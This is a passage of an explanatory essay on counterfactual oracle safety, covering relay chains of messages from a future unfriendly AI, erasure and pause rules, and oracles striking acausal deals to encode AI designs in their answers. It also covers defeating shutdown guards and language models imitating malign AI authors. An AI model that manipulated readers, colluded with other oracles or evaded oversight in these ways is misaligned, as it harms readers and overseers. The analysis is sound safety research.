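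A user called evhub ran into the same difficulty in *Contest*. In evhub's proposal, a person answers a question while consulting the oracle on subquestions, and a program rewards the oracle for matching the person's answer. Rewarding it only when all the subquestions are erased too would remove some opportunities for manipulation, but the oracle would hardly ever be rewarded. evhub suggested making erasure more likely with each subquestion, or giving much larger rewards for deeper erasures. If three answers each have an independent 1% chance of being erased, then once the first is erased, the other two are also erased only once in 10,000 times. For complete erasures to account for half of the expected reward, the reward for a complete erasure would have to be about 10,000 times the reward for a partial one. The other half would still come from cases where people read some of the answers.

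Wei Dai objected that people in the fully erased world would have to do all the work themselves. If every question leads to ten subquestions, three levels down they have 1,111 questions to answer. They would run out of resources, so a forecast of their answer would be useless. Joint erasure causes a similar problem in the relay, because every forecast then describes people who have gone without oracles for the whole horizon. In a discussion of the original oracle paper, someone suggested that an oracle should assume all its future answers will be erased. Someone replied that a user who kept asking and never got an answer would probably behave in very frustrated ways, and the oracle's forecasts would all describe that strange world.

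A shared draw avoids the long odds because it erases all the oracles together 1% of the time, however many there are. A different commenter described a case without a shared draw, in which several groups build counterfactual oracles for the stock market, each with its own random draw. Each oracle learns only from episodes where its own forecast was hidden, but the other groups' forecasts were public in those episodes, so the oracles could still learn to make manipulative predictions.

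Sharing a draw is harder for oracles that run one after another. Suppose a single draw covers all of June. Once people have read the 1 June answer, the next day's oracle can tell there was no erasure. Its reward will be zero whatever it says, so it has no reason to answer well. The operators could prevent this by showing June's oracles only information from before 1 June, but forecasts made late in the month would then use outdated information. They would also have to leave a gap before July's draw, because the horizon of the 30 June oracle extends into July.

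Armstrong cautions that someone has to define the full set of oracles. The draw would leave out any secret oracle and any system that nobody had thought of as an oracle, so people would still read those systems' answers in the other oracles' erasure worlds.

Another commenter proposed skipping the draws and having oracles forecast as if no oracle's prediction could ever be read. This would also deal with a regress in designs where an oracle assumes that it doesn't exist. Such an oracle may forecast that people will build a new oracle to ask the same question, which will forecast another, and so on. But no machine can score these forecasts against events while people are reading oracles' predictions, so the assumption would have to be built into the oracle's model of the world.

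### Stopping for a while after an erasure

cousin_it came to accept a simpler rule in the discussion under *Contest*. Whenever an answer with an N-day horizon is erased, everybody stops using oracles for N days. An erased answer then never shares its horizon with a later answer that people read, and no coincidence of several draws is needed. As long as there is no erasure, people can use oracles as often as they like. cousin_it called this "a big improvement".

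In the June example, an erasure on 28 June means that nobody consults an oracle on 29 June. No message then brings the takeover forward, so the 28 June oracle has no AI within its horizon to reward it. The rule stops the relay, but the 29 June oracle can still carry a message from the AI of 30 June, because that message only has to cross one horizon.

"Erasure insurance" would compensate clients who lose access during a pause. If a single oracle answers one question a day, with a 1% chance of erasure each time, the insurer expects to pay for N days of lost use per hundred questions, where N is the horizon in days. The fair premium is 2% of the value of the answers for a two-day horizon and 30% for a thirty-day one.

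The rule restricts use much more when there are many operators, because one oracle's erasure has to stop all the others. If a hundred oracles each answer once a day, with a 1% chance of erasure per answer, the chance of a day without any erasure is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so operators would rarely have time to use an oracle between pauses. Lowering the chance of erasure to one in a million per answer would reduce pauses to about one every 27 years, but it would also leave few examples to train on and strengthen the AI's motive to write.

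The insurance could also make the erasure world safer. A participant in *Contest* pointed out that because erasure is rare, insurance can make the operators very powerful when it happens. If the chance of erasure is 1%, a premium of $1 million on each question buys a $100 million payout at fair odds. The operators could spend it on guarding the scoring machine and watching for dangerous AI projects, and someone in the discussion wondered whether they could even halt research on advanced AI. Anything that makes a takeover less likely in the erasure world also protects against a message from a single oracle. Still, $100 million won't stop a government or a secret project, and if many operators are insured against the same draw, the insurers must pay all of them at once.

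The pause also has to actually happen, because an oracle forecasts what people would do, whatever they have promised. If it assigns a 10% probability to somebody breaking the pause and publishing a hostile answer, its forecast again gives a tenth of its weight to a world where the relay works. Operators would find the pause most inconvenient when it applied, and the clients of other oracles would press them to ignore it, so a lock that disables the oracles automatically would be more reliable than a promise.

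### Short horizons and dates that no horizon covers

Armstrong also suggested using only oracles that look a few minutes ahead. An AI would then have to take over the world and reward its oracle within those minutes, and a chain would need many links to reach back even a day. He concluded that oracles with shorter horizons can safely have more room in their answers.

If the chance of a takeover is 1% a month, spread evenly, the chance in any ten minutes is about one in 432,000. A sampled note would rarely be hostile, and when it was, the AI behind it would usually have been about to take over the readers' world anyway. Asking for the most probable note gives less protection, because even a takeover chance that small can be enough to make that note hostile. Short horizons also don't help against an AI already hidden in the system where the text is written.

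Limiting oracles to short forecasts rules out most of what people wanted them for. A ten-minute forecast can't contain next year's research, and Wei Dai's winning entry would also need a longer forecast, because it asked for the best posts from a whole future period.

A less disruptive measure is to agree on one date that no oracle's horizon covers. Suppose that date is 15 June. A two-day oracle that answered at 9 a.m. on 13 June would not yet have been scored early on the morning of the 15th, so the last permitted answer is on 12 June. People can start again on 16 June, having missed three days. The AI of 30 June can then influence answers as far back as 16 June, but no earlier. Anyone who read an answer on or before 12 June is safe from it, provided no unfriendly AI arises by itself before the gap.

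The gap must be at least as long as the longest horizon in use, so an oracle that looks a year ahead requires a year's pause. A single violation undoes the protection. If someone asks a question with a one-month horizon on 12 June and publishes the answer, a message can be relayed across the gap.

cousin_it had considered a stricter rule, under which people would use only short-range oracles and never consult one within the prediction range of another. cousin_it saw two drawbacks: the rule needs worldwide coordination, and it protects only the past. People who keep to the rule today protect those who used oracles before them. Their own safety depends on whether others will keep to it over the coming days, in a branch of events where today's answer was hidden. cousin_it expected people to be tempted by the extra power of longer or overlapping ranges. Someone who gives in to that temptation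 endangers people who have already read their answers and can no longer object.

### Cancelling the reward after a takeover

In Armstrong's version of the problem, the oracle cooperates because the AI can reward it. He proposed guarding the oracle with a system that shuts it down, without reward, when a takeover seems imminent. The AI would have to defeat this system from the outside, which Armstrong thought might be harder than disabling its own off switch, since the people who build the oracle also design its defences.

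He would add a steep discount on later rewards. The oracle forecasts some variable for every day of the coming year and, after an erasure, collects a reward each day for accuracy. The operators finalize the total only at the end of the year, and shutting the oracle down cancels all of it.

To see the effect, suppose the reward is 1 a day and each day's reward is worth 0.8 of the one before. The year is worth

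1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … ≈ 5.

An AI takes over at the end of day 20. What remains is worth 5 × 0.8²⁰, or about 0.058. If the AI can at most double that, a cooperative oracle can expect 5.058 instead of 5. Let s be the probability that cooperating leads to a shutdown. Cooperation is a loss when

(1 − s) × 5.058 < 5,

which is true whenever s is above roughly 1.14%. A shutdown risk of 1.2% is therefore enough to make the deal unattractive.

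Cooperating has to add to the oracle's risk. If the guards would shut down the oracle after any takeover, whatever its answer said, passing on the message adds no risk. The remedy works best when the AI has to tamper with the box to reward the oracle, because tampering can set off an alarm. An AI that rewards the oracle by making the oracle's forecasts come true may never need to touch the box.

The limit on how much the AI can reward the oracle also matters. If the AI could multiply the remaining reward by ten, the risk would have to exceed about 9.4%. The discount would have no effect on an AI that could rewrite the whole record, including the first twenty days. The discount also makes the oracle less useful, because nearly 99% of its reward comes from the first twenty days and it has little reason to forecast the rest of the year carefully.

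Wei Dai suggested having an oracle predict crimes, but an oracle can't earn a reward for predicting a crime that destroys its own scoring system. One proposal in *Contest* was to credit the oracle straight away as if an attack were going to happen, and correct the reward later if the machinery survived. The proposal included a box that would destroy itself if anyone tampered with it after an erasure, leaving the oracle with the last default reward set. Wei Dai replied that this wouldn't work for an oracle built by ordinary machine learning. Training continues only in histories where no attack has succeeded, so the oracle would learn never to predict a successful one. It could still learn to predict failed attacks, and Wei Dai thought such a prediction could serve as a warning.

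Another suggestion in the same discussion uses missing records to estimate the threat of attack. After an erasure, the operators choose their security budget for the week at random and record it, and the oracle forecasts the record. Suppose they toss a coin between a high and a low budget, but the oracle gives "high" a 90% probability, probably because most low-budget weeks end without a record. If every high-budget record survives, attacks must be destroying about 89% of the low-budget ones. Readers of this forecast know to spend more on security. An AI that left the recording system running and wrote false entries would defeat the method.

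Cancellation also gives some protection when the oracle is honest. An oracle that gets the same reward after every shutdown, whatever it answered, does best by ignoring the worlds where a shutdown happens. If the guards detect 99% of takeovers in time, a 1% chance of takeover contributes only about 0.01% to the forecast. A sampled note would then be hostile about one time in 10,000, although the single most probable note would still be hostile.

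### Controlling who writes the predicted text

In *Contest*, Wei Dai suggests predicting a research team's private forum. This would keep out ordinary human manipulators, as well as an AI that posts under false names on public sites but hasn't taken over anything. However, the team would lose the work of everybody outside it, and an AI that helped members draft their posts would still be writing part of the forum's content. The proposal works best with a short horizon, because anybody is then less likely to take over the forum before the machine scores the answer.

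A commenter on Armstrong's analysis proposed looking for the AI inside the forecast, using a hypothetical computer that could simulate the whole world except itself. The operators install real alarms around themselves, and if the simulated copy of an alarm goes off, the computer reports an error and withholds the text. If the operators know that only molecular nanotechnology could break their defences, the alarm can be set to detect that, but the computer will then also report an error whenever people develop nanotechnology themselves.

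The same commenter considered searching the simulation for anything that is trying to influence the computer's output. This would catch an AI writing a hostile note, but it would also catch a doctor who types in the results of a medical trial solely to inform people outside the simulation. The commenter suggested exempting anything that runs on neurons and hoping that no AI would make a copy of itself out of neurons. Any filter on motives has this problem, because useful human notes are also written to influence their readers.

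Armstrong also considered building AIs that only look forward, which would have no motive to use the chain. But the AIs in question have escaped control, and their makers may not have considered oracles.

Another commenter hoped that the number of possible AIs would offer protection, because they might compete to influence the same oracle and keep each other's messages from getting through. That would help people who ask for the most probable note, but only if the AIs' texts were extremely varied. It would not change the total chance that a sampled note is hostile.

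Armstrong called preventing unfriendly AIs altogether the best solution, if people can manage it. This would end the relay by removing the AI that starts it. But many of the questions in the contest were meant to help with this task, so a group that wants an oracle's help with AI safety would already need to have solved the problem it is asking about. A friendly AI in the future wouldn't necessarily stop the messages either. Armstrong notes that if several AIs are possible and only the unfriendly ones are willing to accept a loss in one branch for a gain in another, the messages will come from the unfriendly ones.

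### Whether to use such oracles at all

cousin_it entered the ban in *Contest* as a submission in its own right. The argument was that using high-bandwidth oracles would probably make an unfriendly AI both likelier and earlier. Wei Dai, as noted earlier, thought a ban too categorical.

A simple calculation supports Wei Dai for a group acting alone. Suppose a project has a 20% chance of ending in an unfriendly AI if it gets no help, and a 10% chance if it can read honest notes. Each sampled note has a 1% chance of being hostile, and a hostile note is always fatal. With one note, the total risk is

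0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.109,

which is much better than 20%. Even eleven notes leave the project slightly better off than none, if honest notes give the same benefit however many it reads. With twelve, the risk passes 20%, and with fifty it is about 46%. A group that asked for the most probable note would face almost certain disaster with the first one. A total ban is therefore too broad for a careful group, but the margin is small, and the group would have to know its chance of a takeover fairly well to stay within it.

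The calculation leaves out the risk to everybody else. When one group publishes an answer, it changes the erasure world of every oracle whose horizon is still running, which can make answers that other people have already read dangerous. The group benefits from its answer while strangers bear part of the risk, so a rule for everyone makes more sense than leaving each group to weigh its own odds. The pause after an erasure is a much milder rule than a ban, and it would stop the relay if everybody followed it. If the pause can't be enforced, cousin_it's advice to use oracles less as the risk of an unfriendly AI grows is the safer policy.

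## Several oracles producing a dangerous message together

All the messages described so far, including those that a relay chain passes to earlier dates, originate with an unfriendly AI that would have arisen without the oracles' help. Two counterfactual oracles can produce a dangerous message without such an AI. In Armstrong's sketch, each oracle puts into its answer, perhaps in the least significant digits, the design of an unfriendly AI that will reward the other oracle. When erasure hides one answer, people usually still read the other and build the AI it describes, which then gives the highest reward to the oracle whose answer was hidden.

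This resembles acausal trade, which EA Forum's *Acausal trade* defines as cooperation between agents who cannot affect or communicate with each other, but who predict each other's decisions well enough to act for each other's benefit. Armstrong doesn't consider it pure acausal trade, because the AI will probably be able to see both oracles' answers and reward them accordingly. He also doesn't claim that every oracle capable of such a deal would make it. That depends on the oracle's decision theory, its incentives and the operators' precautions.

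### Armstrong's model of the deal

Call the oracles O₁ and O₂. Each has an honest answer (x₁ or x₂) and a manipulative answer (y₁ or y₂) that leads its readers to create an unfriendly AI. Separate random draws erase their answers with probabilities ε₁ and ε₂. If both probabilities are 1%, there are four cases:

| Hidden answers | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.01% | Nobody reads anything, and the honest answers earn the most |
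| Only O₁'s | 0.99% | People read O₂'s answer; if it is y₂, the resulting AI makes y₁ the best answer for O₁ |
| Only O₂'s | 0.99% | People read O₁'s answer; if it is y₁, the resulting AI makes y₂ the best answer for O₂ |
| Neither | 98.01% | People read both answers, and neither oracle earns anything |

Nearly all the harm occurs when people read both answers, and the oracles give that case no weight. As before, the AI can keep its side of the deal just by controlling the quantity that the hidden oracle was asked to forecast.

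Suppose O₂ is going to answer y₂. O₁ cares only about worlds where its own answer is hidden. In a fraction ε₂ of those, O₂'s answer is hidden too and honesty pays better. In the rest, people have read y₂ and the AI favours y₁. The manipulative answer is therefore better for O₁ when

R₁(y₁ | y₂ read) − R₁(x₁ | y₂ read) > [ε₂ / (1 − ε₂)] × [R₁(x₁ | both hidden) − R₁(y₁ | both hidden)],

where R₁ is O₁'s expected reward once erasure has hidden its answer. The left side is what the AI's favour is worth. The last bracket is the accuracy that O₁ gives up by carrying a message when there is no AI to repay it, and O₂'s choice doesn't matter there because nobody reads it. The factor in front is the odds that O₂'s answer is hidden, which is 1/99 at an erasure probability of 1%. Armstrong expects the condition to hold in most cases because this factor is so small.

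Some invented rewards show by how much. Let an honest forecast earn 0.80 in a world without an AI, and a forecast with a message in its digits 0.79. Let the AI give O₁ a reward of 1 for y₁ and 0 for x₁. The left side is then 1 and the right side about 0.0001. O₁'s expected reward, given that its answer is hidden, is:

| | O₂ answers x₂ | O₂ answers y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| O₁ answers x₁ | 0.80 | 0.008 |
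| O₁ answers y₁ | 0.79 | 0.998 |

Both oracles do better if both manipulate than if both are honest. But each does best by matching the other, so mutual honesty and mutual manipulation are both stable once the oracles expect them. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but would each do better chasing a hare if the other didn't turn up.

Using a single draw for both oracles would rule out the two cases where people read only one answer. Operators who run several oracles to compare their answers could arrange this. Armstrong warns that sharing a draw or building only one oracle is not enough unless the oracle is sure that this has been done. An oracle that suspects others exist could describe an AI that searches for them and rewards those that would have done the same.

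Using the rewards above, suppose O₁ assigns probability q to the existence of a partner with its own draw that will choose as O₁ does. Manipulation then has an expected reward of 0.79 + 0.208q, which exceeds 0.80 when q is above about 5%. If the message reduces accuracy by only 0.0001, a probability of one in 2,000 is enough.

cousin_it's reaction was that this could happen early in the development of oracles, because the less an oracle knows, the harder it is to rule out partners. Even one asked about tomorrow's weather might try it. Armstrong replied that the message must actually produce an AI within the time allowed, which he thought not very probable at first. But an AI may not be necessary. If some argument is convincing enough to make people reward every oracle that gives it, an oracle has a reason to give it. People could pay by running a hidden oracle's code again to find out what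 it had predicted, and then telling it that the prediction came true.

### Why a causal oracle does not escape

An obvious precaution is to build oracles that use causal decision theory. Its main rival here is functional decision theory (FDT). *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* explains that an FDT agent also counts some non-causal correlations, but only those that would change if its algorithm had a different output.

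An FDT oracle whose partner reasons the same way treats the two answers as a single choice, so it compares 0.80 with 0.998 and manipulates. A causal oracle takes its partner's answer as given, and Armstrong accepts that two causal oracles won't trade. His assumptions support only the slightly weaker claim that they stay honest as long as each expects the other to be honest.

Now suppose O₁ uses causal decision theory, O₂ uses FDT, and each knows the other's code. Before O₁ decides, O₂ commits to y₂. O₁ works this out from the code and faces a choice between 0.008 for honesty and 0.998 for manipulation, so it answers y₁ on purely causal grounds. O₂ doesn't have to commit in advance, as long as it will answer y₂ whatever O₁ does and is simple enough for O₁ to predict. It therefore has a reason to keep its reasoning easy to model.

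Other agents can also exploit causal reasoning for profit. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 into each box she predicted he would not buy. At least one box must contain money, so a buyer who reasons causally must think one of them is at least 50% likely to be full. He therefore values that box at $1.50 or more and buys it. But if the seller predicts correctly three times in four, the box he chooses is full only a quarter of the time, and he loses 25 cents on average.

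Armstrong regards O₂'s commitment as closer to a trade than to extortion, because it leaves both oracles better off than honesty would. Their readers bear the loss, and O₁ has no reason to object, which makes the arrangement worse for everyone else. Switching O₁ to FDT wouldn't help, since both oracles would then be willing to deal. The deal would fail only if several bargains were possible and the oracles couldn't agree on one.

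Anyone who controlled all the oracles could use simpler remedies. Armstrong asks how to protect one well-designed oracle when strangers run others with weaker security or a different design.

### A decision rule that ignores every offer

His proposal is a hybrid that he calls anti-FDT, or AFDT. The designers choose a default answer, a∅. The oracle then gives the answer a that maximises

𝔼[R₁ | do_F(a∅), do_C(a)].

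The first operation, do_F(a∅), supposes that the oracle's decision procedure outputs the default, with everything that follows for copies of the oracle, simulations of it and agents that predict it. The second, do_C(a), changes only the answer that this particular oracle gives and leaves the rest of that imagined world alone. In the example:

1. O₁ supposes that it will answer a∅, say a blank page. A blank page produces no AI, so O₂ has nothing to gain from y₂, and O₁ concludes that O₂ will answer x₂.
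2. Taking x₂ as fixed, O₁ compares 0.80 for honesty with 0.79 for manipulation, and answers x₁.

O₂ can predict this, so it has no reason to offer the deal. To resist extortion, an FDT agent must learn to distinguish it from fair trade, which is difficult. AFDT avoids the problem by acting as if neither were happening.

The default action, a∅, has to be harmless. Armstrong mentions that when AFDT plays a stag hunt against itself, its default action is also its final one, and the oracles' game has the same structure. If a∅ were y₁, O₁ would expect y₂ and answer y₁.

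A cunning partner can also defeat the rule. If O₂ answers y₂ no matter what, O₁ compares 0.008 with 0.998 in its second step and manipulates after all, so O₂ benefits from seeming inflexible. To resist, O₁ has to notice that O₂ has no real interest in answering y₂ when O₁ answers with a blank page. O₁ must also consider who built O₂, since an earlier agent could have made it unable to give any other answer, to force the deal. In that case, O₁ should ask what that agent would have done if O₁ were going to answer with a blank page.

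Even when AFDT works, it gives the oracle false beliefs about its partner. For example, in a coin game, O₁ wins if the two coins match and O₂ wins if they differ. With heads as its default, O₁ assumes that O₂ will expect heads and play tails, so O₁ plays tails. If O₂ can follow this reasoning, it plays heads and wins. Armstrong accepts such errors so that the oracle will refuse every deal.

AFDT is also a poor rule for an agent to keep, because it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma. An AFDT agent able to design a successor will therefore choose a different rule. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, study when agents keep their properties over time, and sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory. Armstrong says AFDT lacks this stability,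 so an oracle's designers would have to make sure that neither training nor the oracle's own optimisation removed the rule.

The first step has a gap that AFDT inherits from FDT. O₁ must suppose that its algorithm outputs a blank page when it doesn't, which is a mathematical falsehood, like supposing that 7 is even. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that FDT's proponents never explain how to compute the probabilities of outcomes under such a supposition. He wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who makes a given choice, which is an ordinary claim that could be true or false. O₁ would then imagine a different sort of oracle in the same box. That is easier to imagine, but someone would still have to specify how much of O₂'s behaviour would change with it.

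AFDT also stops working if the oracle doesn't know which of several copies it is, so it depends on designers fixing the oracle's position in advance, as described earlier.

A commenter asked how anybody could do this with a model trained with supervised learning. A distant superintelligence simulating the oracle's surroundings could have generated the model's current input and all of its training data, so nothing in the data identifies which box the operators mean. Someone replied that the oracle could be told to assign zero prior probability to worlds where another AI is simulating it, but conceded that this would fail against a superintelligence able to simulate the whole reachable universe.

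The commenter answered that the remedy requires designers to control the model's prior before they build the model. Adding the instruction to the question would achieve nothing, because the simulated oracles could receive the same instruction, and in their simulations the output the superintelligence wanted might get the lowest training loss. This is a serious objection for present methods, which produce models by training and don't let designers write in a prior. AFDT therefore can't be added at the last minute, though it remains open how likely a trained model is to consider that it might be in a simulation at all.

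### Dangerous forecasts without any motive

An oracle without goals would have no reason to make a deal. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) takes up a question from Paul Christiano and concludes that a counterfactual oracle doesn't need a utility function. A plain sequence predictor can also give counterfactual forecasts. But several such predictors can interfere with one another.

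The rival stock-market oracles described earlier produced a dangerous message together because each learned from episodes in which the others' forecasts were public. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* works through the consequences in a case where OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each forecast has to account for the effect of the other, and both oracles can settle only on fixed points, which are self-confirming predictions.

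In Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment, a fictional company with a base of 6 earns 6 if nobody sees a forecast, and 4.2 plus 60% of the forecast if one is published. Suppose two oracles forecast its profit, each with a 1% chance of erasure. If the second oracle forecasts 6, the first should forecast about 7.8. The second should then raise its forecast to about 8.8, and so on. The forecasts settle at 10.39, close to the self-confirming value of 10.5, whereas a lone counterfactual oracle would have forecast 6.

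A commenter on Armstrong's post described a fixed point far more dangerous than an inflated profit forecast. One oracle forecasts stock prices and another forecasts crop yields, each by simulating an approximation of the world in which it doesn't exist. The digits of both forecasts encode the same unfriendly AI. In the crop oracle's simulated world, people read the stock forecast and the AI gets created, then manipulates harvests until the yields encode its source code. The crop forecast is therefore exactly right about what would happen without the crop oracle, and the stock forecast is right about what would happen without the stock oracle for the same reason.

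Making each oracle care only about its current answer doesn't prevent this, and neither does making it reason causally, because the oracles are just predicting each other correctly and aren't optimising anything.

The example shows that such a pair of forecasts would be consistent, but not that real oracles would arrive at it. Oracles that start with ordinary forecasts and adjust them step by step should end up at an ordinary fixed point nearby, as with the company's profit. Their chance of stumbling on digits that encode a working AI is negligible. They would reach such a pair only if some process searched widely among consistent forecasts or preferred some to others. A preference for predictable worlds would be enough, because a harvest controlled by an AI that is copying out a known text would be extremely predictable.

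*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the problem to the oracle's choice of which report to give. Many different reports can remain true once announced, and any rule for picking one of them can be used to steer the world. Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the oracle report a set of values. That suits questions about probabilities, where readers can interpret a set. It is less reassuring for long forecasts, because a list of every text that would remain true once announced would include the text that encodes an AI.

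### Deleting the answers of similar oracles

The commenter who described the stock and crop oracles also proposed a fix. Each oracle should forecast what would happen if every process running its algorithm output nothing. To do this, it searches its simulated world for all processes with the same logical structure as itself, including other agents' attempts to predict it, and deletes their output. With the crop oracle's output deleted, the stock oracle is the only active oracle, so it can behave as a single safe counterfactual oracle. The commenter argued by induction that any number of oracles would then be safe.

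The commenter compared this to simulating the world while changing every calculation of the millionth digit of pi so that the result is 7. Mathematics books in the simulation would print a 7 there, and their counts of the sevens in longer stretches of pi would be off by one. People can easily understand this instruction, but a machine needs a definition of what counts as calculating that digit, and the commenter admitted that one might be hard to state formally. A definition for an oracle would be harder still, because a rival laboratory's system might have quite different code and produce much the same forecasts. A search that is too narrow would miss that system, and one that is too broad would delete human economists.

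Another participant pointed out that one oracle may not know that the other's output has been blanked. A stock oracle that still expects a crop forecast will reason as before. The proposal addresses this by also deleting the stock oracle's predictions of the crop oracle, which requires finding them inside someone else's model. The same participant suspected, but wasn't sure, that having one oracle of each type was still dangerous.

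The induction also leaves some influence in place. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers n oracles that each believe they don't exist, so each forecasts a world containing the other n − 1. For the company with a base of 6, a single oracle forecasts 6. With two oracles, each forecasts 7.8 because it assumes people will read a forecast of 6 from the other. If people respond to the forecasts' common value, each of three oracles forecasts 8.88, and each of ten forecasts about 10.45. The chain always starts with an undisturbed forecast, which makes an encoded AI very unlikely, but with enough oracles the answer still comes close to a self-confirming one.

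The post suggests having the oracle forecast a world where a crude substitute with fixed probabilities had answered in its place. If the substitute always answered 6, the forecast would be 7.8 however many oracles there were, provided that the substitute replaced all of them. The designers would have to choose the substitute themselves, since an oracle that could influence the choice would regain some of its power over the answer.

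### Low-bandwidth oracles in sequence

Low-bandwidth oracles earn their reward in the world where people read their answers, so they can cooperate in a simpler way, using only causal reasoning. Suppose one oracle answers first and a second sees that answer before giving its own. The answers z₁ and z₂ are harmless separately, but together they lead people to create an AI that gives both oracles the maximum reward. If the second oracle sees z₁, it will answer z₂. The first can foresee this, so it answers z₁.

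The same argument applies to any number of oracles, provided that the AI arrives while all their episodes are still running. Even if each oracle can answer only "yes" or "no", twenty answers can pick out one of 1,048,576 messages, so limiting every oracle to a short list does not limit what a series of them can convey. Making each oracle indifferent to its own later rewards doesn't help either, because all their rewards are pending at the same time.

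Counterfactual oracles avoid this problem because the AI exists only in worlds where people have read the answers, and the oracles earn nothing in those worlds. When such oracles do trade with each other, each offers the other something in a world where it earns nothing itself.

An entrant in Armstrong's contest proposed a design that combines the two types. Each oracle picks from a short list but earns a reward only if its answer is erased, and the operators ask one oracle after another until an erasure happens. If each answer has a 1% chance of erasure, the operators would receive twenty answers in a row 82% of the time. Together, these would give them something close to a high-bandwidth answer, such as step-by-step advice on designing a better processor. Stopping at the first erasure also undermines trades between oracles in the series. If the first oracle's answer is erased, the operators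 read no other answers, so no partner in the series can repay it and it has no reason to manipulate them. The second oracle then has nothing to gain from the first, and the same reasoning applies to each later oracle. Oracles outside the series could still offer a deal.

Ordinary low-bandwidth oracles are safer if they answer simultaneously. A causal oracle then can't prompt its partner by going first, and it gains nothing by giving z₁ if its partner is honest. Armstrong considers this arrangement safe for causal oracles and for AFDT, but dangerous for FDT, under which both oracles would choose the pair of answers that earns them the most reward. For causal oracles, safety again depends on neither expecting the other to manipulate. If the operators need the answers in sequence, they can score each one and close its episode before asking the next question. An AI that arises from the last answer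 would then come too late to reward the oracles that gave the earlier ones.

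## Language models that may predict what a future AI would write

The oracles discussed so far are imaginary, but large language models are in daily use and start out as predictors. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text collected largely from the internet. Some of that text comes from AIs, and more of it will in future. A model that continues a document may therefore be predicting what an AI would write, so the 2019 argument about the oracle's note is relevant here too.

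*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines how dangerous this could become. It considers models much stronger than those of 2023 and assumes that training has worked, so that the model really is just predicting. As in cousin_it's version of the oracle problem, the danger can arise without any bad motive in the predictor.

### Cameras and conditioning

A predictive model, in their sense, has an internal picture of the world and uses it to predict what certain instruments, which they call "cameras", will record. A language model's camera is the whole process that turns events into training data: people write, websites publish, and programs collect the pages, filter them and cut them into tokens. The date of collection is another hidden fact that the model has to estimate.

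A prompt conditions the model by supplying text that the camera has supposedly recorded. The model infers which states of the world would most probably have led to that text, then predicts what comes next. It can infer earlier states from later events. For example, if somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday.

People can condition a language model only on things a camera could record, such as a web page announcing a proof, and not on whether the proof is correct. Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it generated text saying that no single solution exists. When they changed the heading to describe a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model generated text that claimed a full solution and began to outline it. This was only a prediction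 of a document that claims to solve the problem, which a fraud or a hostile AI could also write.

### Why asking for better work changes the likely author

Hubinger and colleagues use chess to show that the better AIs become, the more likely it is that an AI wrote a given high-quality text. An exceptionally strong game of chess was almost certainly played by outstanding humans in 1990 and by a computer in 2022.

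Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that an AI wrote the document it is continuing, and the prompt describes an answer so good that an AI would be fifty times likelier than a person to produce it. Then

P(AI | answer) = (0.01 × 50) / (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.34.

If the answer were 99 times as likely given an AI author, the probability that an AI wrote it would be 50%, and at 1,000 times it would be 91%. Not every AI author is unfriendly, and if one in five were, the 34% chance of an AI author would mean about a 7% chance of an unfriendly one.

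In the earlier examples, a sampled note was hostile about as often as an unfriendly AI took over in the erasure world. Asking a language model for brilliant work adds to that risk because, unlike asking for next week's note, it selects for worlds where something capable of such work is the writer.

The chance of getting an AI author's text also depends on how the model picks its words. Sampling produces such text 34% of the time in this example. Many users instead have the model take the most likely next token at every step, in which case the AI's text appears only once an AI author is probable enough. Suppose an AI would always open with one particular word, while the most common opening among human authors has a 20% share. When the probability of an AI author is 1%, the human opening is much more likely, so the model picks it. At 34%, the human opening has a probability of about 13% (0.66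 × 0.20) and the AI's has at least 34%, so the model starts on the AI's text, and each further word makes an AI author look more probable.

A model's own output can also change its estimate of who is writing. Hubinger and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, and it ended by attributing the article to "an AI writer". When they asked for the author's name before the article, it gave the name Sophia. They suggest that the model may have recognized its own prose as typical of an AI, although this version had also been trained as an assistant, which could have biased it towards calling itself one. A perfect predictor wouldn't, on average, shift towards predicting an AI author as it wrote, because its samples would be indistinguishable from real text. The shift happens when a model is better at recognizing machine-written text than at avoiding producing it, and Hubinger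 and colleagues expect recognition to be easier.

The case that worries them most is a prompt that presents a complete solution to AI alignment, dated one year in the future. People are very unlikely to find one that soon, so the model has to compare that explanation with other improbable ones, such as a deceptive AI publishing a false solution to manipulate whoever reads the prediction. Such an AI would only have to post some plausible research where the camera would record it. It could have the same motives as an AI that writes the oracle's note.

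The predictor doesn't have to be superintelligent to be harmful. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should take that researcher's advice, and Hubinger and colleagues think hundreds of such people could threaten humanity's survival.

They also claim that models should start predicting malign superintelligences before any exist. A good predictor always gives some probability to such an AI having written part of its data, even if none exists, and asking it for superhuman work raises that probability. This is right about which author the model may try to imitate, but it doesn't show that the model will imitate that author well. An early model's attempt will mostly resemble the villains in its training data. For example, in *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) started a reply for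 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in which it was about to mention its secret goal, and the model filled in "making paperclips", the stock goal of AIs in takeover stories. They find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training encouraged this particular goal.

### Safe only where people were safe anyway

If unfriendly AIs are unlikely to exist in the future, a language model asked to forecast future research will probably produce what people would write, and the text will be safe to read, but if such AIs are likely to exist, it will probably produce what one of them would write. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that, unless somebody finds a way around this, predictive models do not reduce the overall risk, because they work only where things would have gone well without them.

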